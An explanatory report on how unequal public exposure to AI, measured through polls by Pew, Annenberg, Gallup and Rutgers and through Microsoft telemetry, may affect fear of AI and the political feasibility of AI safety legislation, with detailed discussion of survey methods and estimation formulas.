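# How uneven public exposure to AI shapes the political feasibility of safety governance

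## What exposure to AI is and how it could affect safety law

Exposure to AI is how much contact a person has with artificial intelligence, through using it, hearing about it or living with its effects. It varies widely. Some people work all day with software that writes, plans and runs programs on its own, while others have never used a chatbot. Governments are deciding whether to place legal requirements on the companies that build the most capable systems, and in a democracy such laws depend partly on what voters fear and want. Public opinion researchers therefore ask whether exposure changes those fears and wants, and in which direction.

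It is not obvious how exposure to AI affects people's views of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years. Among people aged 65 and older, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect. The older group was less pessimistic but no more hopeful, with 15% expecting a positive effect, against 14% of the younger group. More of the older group were unsure (21% against 8%), and this 13-point difference is as large as the difference in pessimism. The two groups also differ in many ways besides chatbot use.

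### Four kinds of exposure

Pollsters mostly measure how often people use AI, but they define users differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, defines a non-user as someone who never used AI in the past month, a light user as someone who used it between once and "a few times", and a heavy user as someone who used it "many times" or "almost every day". Pew counts anyone who ever uses a chatbot as a user. A woman who uses AI only to ask a chatbot about her tax return each spring is a user by Pew's definition and, in most months, a non-user by Annenberg's. Both definitions rely on what people remember and admit. Telemetry, the usage data that software records automatically, avoids that problem, but it usually covers one company's product and doesn't record the user's politics.

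Awareness is how much a person says they have heard or read about AI, and it does not always match use. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 53% of non-users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, while 9% of heavy users had heard only a little or nothing. A person can follow news about AI closely and avoid using it as a result, or use a chatbot at work every day without much interest in the subject.

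Depth of exposure is the capability of the AI systems a person has used. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best, although many people would expect an AI they can talk to to be the smartest. Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, as saying that the free voice mode fumbled very simple questions, while the most expensive version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could work for an hour on its own and restructure a whole body of code, or find and exploit security holes. Karpathy attributed the difference partly to training. Programming tasks have checkable results, such as whether a test passes, which suits reinforcement learning (training by reward), whereas good writing is hard to score. He added that business customers pay more for programming work,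 so companies assign more staff to it.

A person can therefore talk to a chatbot ten times a day and know less about what AI can do than a programmer who first tried an agent last week. Karpathy offered this observation without measurements, and it would be hard to confirm with ordinary poll questions. Pew asked people which of seven chatbot brands they use, but one brand can offer both a weak free model and a strong paid one.

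People also come across AI without choosing to use it, whether inside a product, at work, in the news, or through a nearby data center (a building full of the computers that AI runs on). Much of this contact goes unnoticed. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* describes a Gallup study of nearly 4,000 US adults in late 2024, in which 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, though 99% had used at least one of six types of product that Gallup counted as AI-enabled. Gallup's category is broad. It includes weather apps, streaming services and online shops, and using these teaches people little about advanced AI.

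Contact with AI through work or where people live is harder to miss. A translator whose clients have switched to machine translation, or a family fighting a data center behind its house, has a good deal of exposure to AI, even if they have never used a chatbot. Annenberg's researchers therefore ask about worry over lost jobs or hours, and about new data centers in the respondent's area, separately from AI use.

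### Safety governance and consumer rules

Safety governance means rules that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. A government might require developers to test a new model before release, for instance to find out how much it would help someone break into computer networks. It might require them to report dangerous incidents or get a license to build the most capable models. Legislators can also make developers liable for damage their systems cause, or limit how far and how fast development goes.

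Most other AI rules protect people as customers, viewers or employees. Examples include labels on AI-made pictures and limits on how companies use personal data. Some rules, such as liability, can serve both this purpose and safety. The politics of the two differ, though. Viewers can see a label and judge whether they like it, but they can't see an accident that a safety rule prevented. Safety rules also fall mainly on a few companies, each with a lot to lose and the money to argue its case.

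Polls seldom separate support for AI safety law from support for AI regulation in general. Annenberg asks whether government regulation of AI has so far been insufficient, excessive or about right, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar headline question. Respondents decide for themselves what "regulation" covers. In its two 2026 waves, Annenberg asked about thirteen areas that AI might help or harm, including household utility costs, children's safety online and competition with China. None of them concerns a catastrophic accident or the loss of human control over AI systems. A respondent who wants more regulation may have any of these areas in mind, or something else.

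The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked a question closer to safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll in which Americans rated how important "keeping AI under human control" should be in their government's approach. Someone can rate that aim extremely important and still oppose licensing or any other particular rule.

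### What makes a law politically feasible

Political feasibility is how likely a policy is to be adopted, and to last, if people with power try to bring it about. The condition that someone tries comes from political philosophy, where Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) proposed two tests, quoted in full in Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). Under the yes-or-no test, an outcome is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, one that nobody can breach anywhere, such as a law of physics. The comparative test ranks outcomes by how likely a person who tries for them is to succeed, given soft constraints such as budgets, party loyalties and public opinion, which vary from place to place and year to year.

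Hardly any proposed AI law conflicts with a hard constraint, so the comparative test does most of the work. Suppose that no law passes unless somebody attempts it. Then

P(law) = P(attempt) × P(law | attempt)

and feasibility is the last term alone. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, shows why it should not slide into the overall probability. Australia will almost certainly never invade Tuvalu, yet an invasion is perfectly feasible for Australia. Similarly, a bill on testing before release may have almost no chance this year because no committee chair will schedule it, and might pass comfortably if it reached a vote.

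The definition's weak spot is the idea of trying. Southwood imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps with a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot bring himself to enter the water and save a drowning person. Under the definition, the rescue is feasible because he would succeed if he tried, and many people find that wrong. A legislator who privately favors a safety law but dreads the industry's campaign spending may be in a similar position. Southwood also presses a problem that arises for legislatures, whose members may each be able to do their part but still be unable to act together.

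Still, separating the two terms of the product is useful because public opinion affects both. Voters who care strongly can push a reluctant politician to attempt a law, and they can also make an attempt already under way more likely to succeed, since colleagues become nervous about voting no. An observer sees only whether a law exists. When a popular rule fails to appear, either term may be the cause, and the remedies differ. A policy must also last, which matters for AI in particular because opinion may shift while the law is in force as more people start using the technology.

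### Two routes from exposure to law

Exposure to AI might affect safety law through fear. Using AI, reading about it or losing work to it changes a person's risk perception, meaning how likely and how bad they expect harm from AI to be, and this affects the demand for rules. Politicians can ignore that demand until it has salience, meaning that voters give AI real weight alongside issues such as prices and health care, and until unions, campaign groups or other organizations turn it into pressure. A law then becomes more likely.

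Any of these links can break. Someone who fears AI may distrust the government too much to ask it for rules, and someone who wants rules may still vote based on food prices. Some kinds of exposure skip links. For example, people who live near a planned data center can organize effectively without having any opinion about advanced AI. Heavy users whose income depends on an AI model also have a reason to oppose any rule that would delay the next version, whatever they think of the dangers.

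The other route is manipulation. A campaigner can use AI to write thousands of persuasive messages, hold conversations that change people's minds, or fake a recording of an opponent. Exposure to AI may make people easier or harder to manipulate, and it is unclear which. Frequent users could learn to recognize fakes and slanted answers. They could also come to trust AI in ways a persuader can exploit, and daily use gives a chatbot many more chances to influence them. The resulting opinions, including opinions about AI law, feed back into the route through fear. An interested company or government could use AI to weaken or inflame public demand for rules on AI, and would have the most success with the groups that resist least.

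On the first route, two expectations compete. One is that people who use AI every day become less afraid of it. They come to find it handy and slightly dull, they see less risk in it, and their demand for rules weakens. If that is right, support for safety law is strongest early in AI's spread through a population, and every year of delay makes a law harder to pass. The other is that experience makes people want rules more, because they run into errors and fakes and notice how quickly the systems improve. Delay would then reduce public support only slightly, whatever its other effects.

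Pew's comparison of young and old people seems to support the rival expectation, but people who take up AI may already have differed from those who do not, which researchers call a selection effect. People may also want rules for a technology they do not fear. Most drivers, for example, are not afraid of their cars, yet there is no large movement to abolish the driving test.

### How to read a poll on AI

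Much of the evidence on these questions comes from polls, which vary a lot in quality. In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. The Pew Research Center, for example, mails letters to randomly chosen addresses from the US Postal Service's list and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. Opt-in panels recruit volunteers through advertisements and email lists and pay them small rewards, and some volunteers click through the questions as fast as they can. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% fell for at least one trap. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

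Bogus respondents in opt-in polls can bias studies of exposure as well as add random noise. Mercer found that they disproportionately claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic, probably falsely in many cases, and tended to answer yes to whatever they were asked. An opt-in poll can therefore include many people who falsely appear to be young, heavy AI users and who also agree with the next question. Trap questions remove most of these respondents. When Mercer dropped everyone who failed them, the share who said yes to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions fell from 7% to 1%. AI may make this screening harder, because some people now use it to fake survey responses at scale, as the Pew Research Center has warned.

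Probability samples also have a weakness. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They have a stake in the question because they work for a survey firm that conducts both probability and nonprobability polls, but Pew's figures partly support them. In February 2026, 87% of the panel members Pew approached took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had ignored the original letter, declined to join or since dropped out. Pew weights its results to match the population on age, education, frequency of internet use and other traits, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as a general liking for new technology.

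The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a percentage near 50 it is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the effective sample size, the number of respondents after a reduction that allows for weighting. Annenberg's 1,320 respondents in the summer of 2026 had the statistical value of about 790, which gives ±3.5 percentage points. Subgroups do much worse. With the same reduction, the margin is about ±8 for the survey's 253 non-users and ±6 for its 483 heavy users. The margin on the difference between two groups is larger again (the square root of the sum of the squares), so a gap of less than about ten points between heavy users and non-users in that survey could be chance. The 13-point gap in pessimism between Pew's youngest and oldest adults is safe by this standard, since its margin is about five. Pew's figures for people who had heard nothing at all about AI are another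 matter. There were 127 of them, with a margin of ±10, and they will only get scarcer.

The wording of a survey question can change the result more than sampling does. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 36% of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, and 16% said they used a chatbot that often. Both figures come from the same respondents. Pew also changed its chatbot question between 2024 and 2026, from whether people had ever used one to whether they ever use one, so the results from those years are not quite comparable.

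A single poll can't show that using AI changed anyone's mind. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026, so its researchers can see whether a person's answers change when their AI use does. That is better than comparing users with non-users once, but something else, such as a new job, could have changed both their use and their opinions. To rule that out, researchers have to randomly assign who uses AI.

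## Who uses AI and who has barely met it

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, with rates of 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South (Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*). Generative AI is software that writes text or makes images, sound or code on request. The Global North here means wealthy industrial countries, including South Korea and Japan, and the Global South includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

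### Use by country

Microsoft has produced comparable estimates since the first half of 2025. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), except the US figure for early 2025, which comes from the technical paper behind the series, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from news accounts of Microsoft's September 2026 report.

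| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 26.3% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 28.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 31.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 33.0% |

The latest US figure is a little less certain than the others because it comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item that presents the United Arab Emirates' first-quarter share as new. But its other numbers match the other accounts, and a rise of 1.7 points fits the US trend.

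The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but has hardly changed in proportion. The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's in early 2025 and 1.78 times a year later, because use grew by about a quarter in both. Microsoft's statement that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North is also based on percentage points. Percentage points are the right unit for politics, since each one is another person in a hundred with first-hand experience of AI, but they are a poor guide to how quickly the technology is reaching poorer countries.

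The countries with the highest AI use are rich and mostly small. According to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, the United Arab Emirates reached 73.3% in the second quarter and Singapore 64.3%, with Ireland, France and Norway just below 50%. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranked 21st. Thailand was at 13.4%.

AI use has climbed fastest in South Korea, from 25.9% in early 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft links part of that rise to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which handled Korean much better than its predecessors. If that is right, a country's exposure to AI can jump within months for reasons that have little to do with its wealth or its government.

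### How Microsoft gets from computer records to a share of the population

For Microsoft's measure of AI use, Misra and colleagues start from telemetry that Windows computers send to the company when their owners allow it, rather than from a survey. The telemetry shows visits to any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. That threshold seems to refer to time at the computer, not time with AI, because its stated purpose is to keep occasional users from lowering the AI share.

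Some owners refuse to send data, and in parts of Europe most do. Where a country's opt-in rate falls below the world average, the researchers mix its AI share with the global one:

a = w × (country's share) + (1 − w) × (global share)

Here w is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global opt-in rate. The result, a, is the estimated share of Microsoft users who use AI. To extend it to people without a Windows computer, the researchers calculate a device factor, d, from the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, x:

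d = 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − lowest x) / (90th percentile of x − lowest x)

Multiplying the two gives the share of people who use AI on a computer, D = a × d. The share who use it on a phone, M, is D times the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. Finally, the researchers add the two and subtract the overlap, on the assumption that using AI on a phone and using it on a computer are statistically independent:

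AI user share = D + M − D × M

Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users who send data use AI, compared with 20% worldwide, and its opt-in rate is half the global average. The mixing step cuts the country's share from 30% to 25%. If its device factor is 0.55 and mobile traffic equals desktop traffic, D and M are both 13.75%, and the final estimate is 25.6%. Without the mixing step, it would be 30.3%. A country's estimate can therefore fall by almost five points because many of its people value their privacy and don't share their data.

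The overlap between computer and phone users matters even more. Misra and colleagues concede that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too, and they expect this to inflate the estimate slightly, but the effect could be much larger. If everyone in the invented country who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true share would be 13.75%, about half the published figure.

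Other assumptions probably push the estimates down. Where the mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the researchers replace it with that average, which lowers the estimates for countries whose people rely most on phones. Windows records also miss people who own no computer and use Meta's assistant in WhatsApp on their phones.

The poorest countries have the weakest estimates. The device factor includes a constant of 0.1, so the country with the fewest computers counts as if a tenth of its working-age people had one. Misra and colleagues added the constant because the results otherwise looked unrealistically low. Many African countries, including the three most populous in sub-Saharan Africa, also have too little data for their own estimates, so the researchers give them regional averages. Nigeria gets the same 8.71% as Ghana, Mali and Niger, although Ghana's income per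 person is more than three times Niger's. Ethiopia gets an East African average of 6.37%, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo a Central African average of 7.04%. South Africa has its own estimate, which IT-Online, a South African technology publication, gives as 23.1% in early 2026.

Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is also limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Iran and Russia still appear in Microsoft's list of the fifteen fastest-growing economies, with gains of 31% and 25% since early 2025. Those gains start from estimated shares of 9.6% and 7.6%, so a small change in who sends data could produce them.

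Estimates of AI use in China differ by hundreds of millions of people. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share using AI there rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular free chatbot in January 2025, which would mean more than 195 million users. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state agency that surveys internet users, counted 515 million in June 2025. The agency's surveys include children and older people, which explains part of the difference but can't account for a factor of more than two.

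Europe has good surveys against which to check Microsoft's estimates. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft put AI use at 28.7% in Denmark and 27.8% in Italy. In a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, 48% of Danes and 20% of Italians aged 16 to 74 said they had used generative AI. Mixing a global average into the estimates would narrow the gap between European countries in this way. Misra and colleagues noticed that Denmark uses less AI than its income predicts, and suggested public sentiment or regulation as possible reasons. The survey makes it more likely that the shortfall comes from the estimation method.

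Microsoft's world total also looks too low. Its estimate for the second half of 2025, 16.3% of working-age people, comes to about 860 million. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone in October 2025, and it does not offer ChatGPT in China. Some of those users were over 64 or had two accounts, but Microsoft's total should still include nearly all of them, plus everyone who used AI in China or used only a rival product elsewhere. Microsoft's figures are better for following trends or telling high-use countries from low-use ones than for ranking countries with similar rates or counting users.

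### Awareness across countries

In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. Its correlation with income per person was 0.81. (A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Misra and colleagues compare countries' rankings on income and AI use and find a similar correlation of 0.83. Part of that correlation is built in, because Microsoft's formula for AI use multiplies by computer ownership, and richer countries own more computers. The link between wealth and exposure does not depend on that formula, because Pew's survey also shows it.

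Awareness and use of AI still don't match in some places. Japan had the highest awareness of Pew's 25 countries, yet Microsoft ranked it 56th in the world for use at about the same time. Few people there had tried AI, and the chatbots of the time were noticeably worse in Japanese than in English. By the second quarter of 2026, Japan's usage share had reached 24.7%, still below Italy's. Comparing countries by awareness would class Japan as highly exposed, while comparing them by use would put it in the middle.

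### Who uses chatbots within a country

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots. Use was much more common among the youngest adults (66%) than the oldest (23%). Older Americans also vote at much higher rates than young ones, so voters have less experience of chatbots than the adult population.

AI use among Americans varies about as much with education as with age. Pew found in early 2025 that 52% of those with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with no education beyond high school. Overall use has risen since then, so these figures are a better guide to the size of the gap than to current use.

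Women have caught up with men in number of ChatGPT users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted accounts by whether the owner's first name was typically masculine or feminine. Among users they could classify, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. The method doesn't depend on people's memory of their use, but it misses people whose names fit neither group and covers only one product. It also counts a person who asks one question a week the same as one who works with ChatGPT all day, so men could still be using it more.

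In Pew's 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, about seven in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots, compared with 58% of white teenagers. This reverses the usual digital divide, in which white Americans adopt a technology first. The teenagers surveyed will reach voting age within a few years.

Europe shows the same divide by age. Across the European Union, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025, compared with 64% of those aged 16 to 24, according to Eurostat. Use also varied widely between member states, with Denmark at 48% and Romania at 18%. An older Romanian probably has far less experience with AI than a Danish student, though both live under the same EU law on AI.

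Nam reports that users in the Global South lean towards learning and building skills, while those in the North more often use AI for shopping, searching for information and getting feedback. Küstür (2026), in *Yapay zekâ kullanımı yüzde 18,8'e çıktı*, points out that this finding is based only on consumer use of Copilot, a small part of the market. If it holds more widely, a typical user in Nairobi would use AI as a tutor, while one in Chicago would use it as a better search engine.

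### Why people do not use AI

Some people do not use AI because they can't. Microsoft sets AI use beside the shares of people who have electricity, internet access and basic digital skills. If each group sits inside the one before it, subtracting one share from the next shows where people drop out:

| Out of every 100 people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| No electricity | 1.9 | 11.1 |
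| Electricity but no internet | 8.0 | 23.2 |
| Internet but no basic digital skills | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Basic digital skills but no AI use | 42.6 | 32.8 |
| AI use | 27.5 | 15.4 |

The subtraction is rough because it assumes that nobody without basic digital skills uses AI, and it combines a figure for working-age people with figures for whole populations. Still, it suggests that lack of access or skills accounts for about 60% of non-use in the South and about 40% in the North.

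Misra and colleagues argue that demand for AI already exists in the least connected countries and that the main obstacle to using it is internet access. They divide the share of each country's people who use AI by the share who are online, which raises the figure from 10% to 33% for Pakistan and from 12% to 34% for Zambia. Across the 15 least connected countries that have their own estimates, 23% of people online use AI, compared with an average of 20% elsewhere.

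Two things weaken this argument. Where few people are online, those who are tend to be young, urban and educated, and these groups use AI more everywhere, so connecting a village in rural Pakistan would not add people like the students of Lahore. Misra and colleagues accept that newly connected users may differ from early ones. The division also magnifies errors. Burundi, for which there is only a regional average, comes out with 55% of its connected people using AI, a higher rate than in France or Norway. An artificial floor on computer ownership helps to produce this result and may also raise the figures for some of the 15 countries in the comparison.

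The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists poor internet connectivity as one of several limits on AI adoption in poorer regions, along with weak electricity, data, skills, management and institutions.

That leaves the large group in the fourth row, who could use AI but don't. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, the most common reason Europeans gave for not using generative AI was that they had no need for it. Unfamiliarity explains only some non-use, at least in the United States, where more than half of the non-users in Annenberg's summer survey had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Non-users include both people who see no need for AI and people who object to it. The difference matters to politicians because the objectors may have firm views on how to regulate AI, while the others may have none.

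### Why estimates for the same country disagree

Researchers at Rutgers University find that 72% of Americans have used at least one major AI tool. Pew puts the share at 49% and Microsoft at 33%. The highest of the four shares comes from Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, in which 253 of 1,320 respondents said they had not used AI in the past month, so about 80% had, before weighting.

| Source | People covered | What counts as use | Share |
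|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | US adults | Any use of AI in the past month | about 80%, unweighted |
| Rutgers | US adults | Ever used a major AI tool | 72% |
| Pew | US adults | Uses chatbots at all | 49% |
| Microsoft | Ages 15 to 64 | Used a generative AI product in the quarter, estimated from telemetry | 33% |

Annenberg's share for one month is higher than Rutgers's share for a whole lifetime, even though a shorter period should produce a lower number. The most likely reason is that people interpret the word "AI" broadly. Someone who reads the automatic summary above search results may count that as using AI, but would not name it as a tool they had tried. Similarly, in Pew's survey, many more people said they interacted with AI several times a day than said they used a chatbot that often.

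The gap between the Rutgers and Pew figures has several possible causes. The Rutgers figure includes people who tried a tool once in 2023 and never went back, and it covers more than chatbots. Rutgers also recruits respondents from online panels of volunteers, who spend more time on the internet than average, and some of them say yes to almost anything. Without a survey that asks the same people both questions, no one can tell how much each cause contributes to the gap.

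Pew and Microsoft disagree more than their headline figures suggest. Pew includes people aged 65 and over, who make up a little under a quarter of American adults and seldom use chatbots, whereas Microsoft leaves them out. If 23% of adults are in the older group and 23% of them use chatbots, the share among adults under 65 must be about

(49 − 0.23 × 23) / 0.77 ≈ 57%

The two estimates therefore differ by about 24 points. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, because Pew counts people who open a chatbot twice a year and would not appear in every quarter's telemetry. The rest probably comes from how Microsoft extrapolates from Windows computers to the whole population, since many Americans use iPhones and Macs. The Danish comparison supports this explanation. Pew is the better guide to Americans' contact with chatbots.

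The sources can even disagree about direction. Annenberg's panel recorded a fall in heavy use from 38% to 34% between spring and summer 2026, while 凤凰网 reports a rise in Microsoft's US share over roughly the same months. For a panel, the margin of error on such a change depends on how many people switched groups:

1.96 × √((s − c²) / n)

Here s is the share who moved into or out of heavy use, c is the net change, and n is the effective sample size, about 740 for the people interviewed both times. If a fifth of them moved, the margin is about 3.2 points and the fall is probably real. If a third did, the margin is about 4.1 points and chance could explain the fall. Annenberg also held its summer interviews in June and July, when students and teachers have less reason to use AI every day. Both results could be true if more Americans are using AI occasionally and fewer are using it constantly.

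### How deep the experience goes

All these figures are counts of people, so someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe in May counts as much as someone who ran several agents every day that month. There is much less evidence on how deeply people use AI, and the companies hold most of it.

Payment is a rough sign of who has used the most capable systems, since these usually cost money. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid for it. Some non-paying users will have had access to a strong model through an employer, and some subscribers will have used theirs only for simple tasks such as writing emails.

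In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a more direct measure: the share of people using reasoning models each day. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and at the time they were much better than ordinary chatbots at mathematics and programming. Before GPT-5's release, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used one on a given day. Days after the release, the shares were 7% and 24%. They rose because GPT-5 passed hard questions to a reasoning model automatically, so people used one without choosing to.

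These numbers are more than a year old, and the free products have improved a great deal since, but they still show how much a company's default settings determine what the public knows about AI. Reasoning models had been available to any paying subscriber for nearly a year before GPT-5, yet most ChatGPT users had probably never tried one.

Language affects depth as well. Microsoft compares how OpenAI's models performed in English and Japanese on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, got 70% right in English and 50% in Japanese. With GPT-4o the scores were 89% and 80%. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. A Japanese speaker who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 had therefore used a worse system than an American who did the same, and their impression is now even more out of date. Scores in languages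 with less written material online are probably further behind, but the average gap with English has also narrowed across the 14 languages in a wider comparison Microsoft cites, which include Swahili and Yoruba.

Agents have spread fastest among programmers. Microsoft reports that completed pull requests (proposals to change a project) associated with AI agents on GitHub, its site for storing and sharing code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase. The number of people using agents did not necessarily grow as much, because one developer with several agents can produce dozens of pull requests a day.

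Microsoft estimates that the United States had about 2.2 million software developers in 2025, roughly 1% of working-age Americans and 3% of those it counts as AI users. Not every developer uses agents, and a growing number of people who are not developers use them to create programs by describing what they want in plain language. But if agents were still mainly a programmer's tool in early 2026, the people with the deepest experience of AI were at most a few percent of its users, and they were unusually well paid and mostly male.

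People in rich and poor countries may also differ in how deeply they use AI, which the adoption gap does not measure. The World Bank advises developing countries to adapt low-cost, task-specific AI systems to local languages and needs, and to leave building frontier models to others. A farmer might benefit more from an app that identifies crop diseases than from a general chatbot, but she would then count as an AI user without having any experience of the systems that safety laws are meant to govern.

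## Whether using AI makes people less afraid of it

People who use AI often expect less harm from it than people who do not. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month thought it would affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users is well beyond its margin of error. Even among heavy users, though, as many expected a negative effect as a positive one. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys with differently worded questions and found that more Americans were negative about AI than positive in all five.

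Other pollsters find a similar gap between users and non-users. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans whether they felt more anxious or more hopeful about AI. Of those who used it rarely or never, 58% were more anxious and 11% more hopeful. Of frequent users, 26% were more anxious and 40% more hopeful. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, in which 60% of those who never used AI said it made them anxious and 59% angry. Among daily users, 28% said it made them anxious and 18% angry.

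By contrast, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found little difference in worry between daily users and other adults. In July 2026, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, against half of all 5,154 adults surveyed. Daily users were 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried, a gap of less than three points. The gap is small partly because the comparison groups weekly users with people who never use AI. But when Annenberg's light users and non-users are grouped the same way, 44% of them still expect harm, against 29% of heavy users. Rutgers recruits from volunteer panels, where careless respondents can blur a real difference. Worry also differs from expecting harm, since a daily user can think AI will do the country good on balance and still worry about it.

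### What heavy users are less worried about

Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in thirteen areas, seven in its spring survey and six in the summer. The table gives the share of each group who expected a somewhat or very negative effect. The gap is the non-users' share minus the heavy users' share.

| Area | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% | 18 |
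| Medical research | 27% | 17% | 10% | 17 |
| Government services | 40% | 33% | 24% | 16 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% | 11 |
| The economy | 44% | 39% | 34% | 10 |
| Accuracy of news | 57% | 50% | 49% | 8 |
| The environment | 54% | 47% | 46% | 8 |
| Mental health | 47% | 50% | 45% | 2 |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% | 1 |
| Creative arts | 41% | 46% | 41% | 0 |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% | −1 |
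| Household utility costs | 34% | 39% | 38% | −4 |
| US competition with China | 37% | 43% | 45% | −8 |

Only the gaps for education, medical research and government services are clearly too large to be due to chance. Heavy users seem more worried than non-users about competition with China, but only because 40% of non-users had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 62% of each group expected harm.

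Heavy users and non-users agree about privacy and jobs, where the harm comes mostly from what companies do with AI. Finding a chatbot helpful does not protect anyone from an employer who replaces staff with one. Among people who work, 46% of non-users and 42% of heavy users told Annenberg they were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI.

The areas with large gaps are harder to interpret. Heavy users have direct experience of learning with AI, so it makes sense that 44% of them expect it to be good for education, compared with 14% of non-users. But the widest gap in optimism is over medical research, where 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expect a positive effect, even though using a chatbot to write emails teaches people little about drug discovery. Users may be generalizing from how capable their chatbot seems, or people who already expected a lot from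 science may have been more likely to take up AI.

### Why young people are more pessimistic

Young Americans use AI more than older ones but are more likely to expect harm from it, which seems to contradict the idea that using AI makes people less afraid of it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and older. In the younger group, 31% were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, compared with 6% of the older group. Yet 37% of the younger group expected AI to harm them personally, compared with 28% of the older group, and more of them also expected it to harm society.

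Differences in use cannot explain why young adults are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. Adults aged 30 to 49 are about as likely to use chatbots daily as those under 30 (34% and 31%), but only 39% of them expect AI to harm society, against 48% of the younger group. In Annenberg's figures, the age gap is the reverse of what use alone would predict. If pessimism depended only on whether people were non-users, light users or heavy users, 38% of adults under 30 and 42% of those 65 and older would be pessimistic, given the mix of these groups at each age. The actual shares were 47% and 30%.

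Both patterns can be true because age and AI use are each associated with differences in pessimism. Gallup's survey covered only people aged 14 to 29, and among them daily users were much less anxious and angry than non-users. Young people are more afraid to begin with, whether or not they use AI.

One reason may be that young people have more to lose. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski, quoted in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), suggests that young people's rising anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, and notes that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 50% of those 65 and older. The gap was wider for those who expected it to be bad for the environment (67% against 35%), a concern that has little to do with careers.

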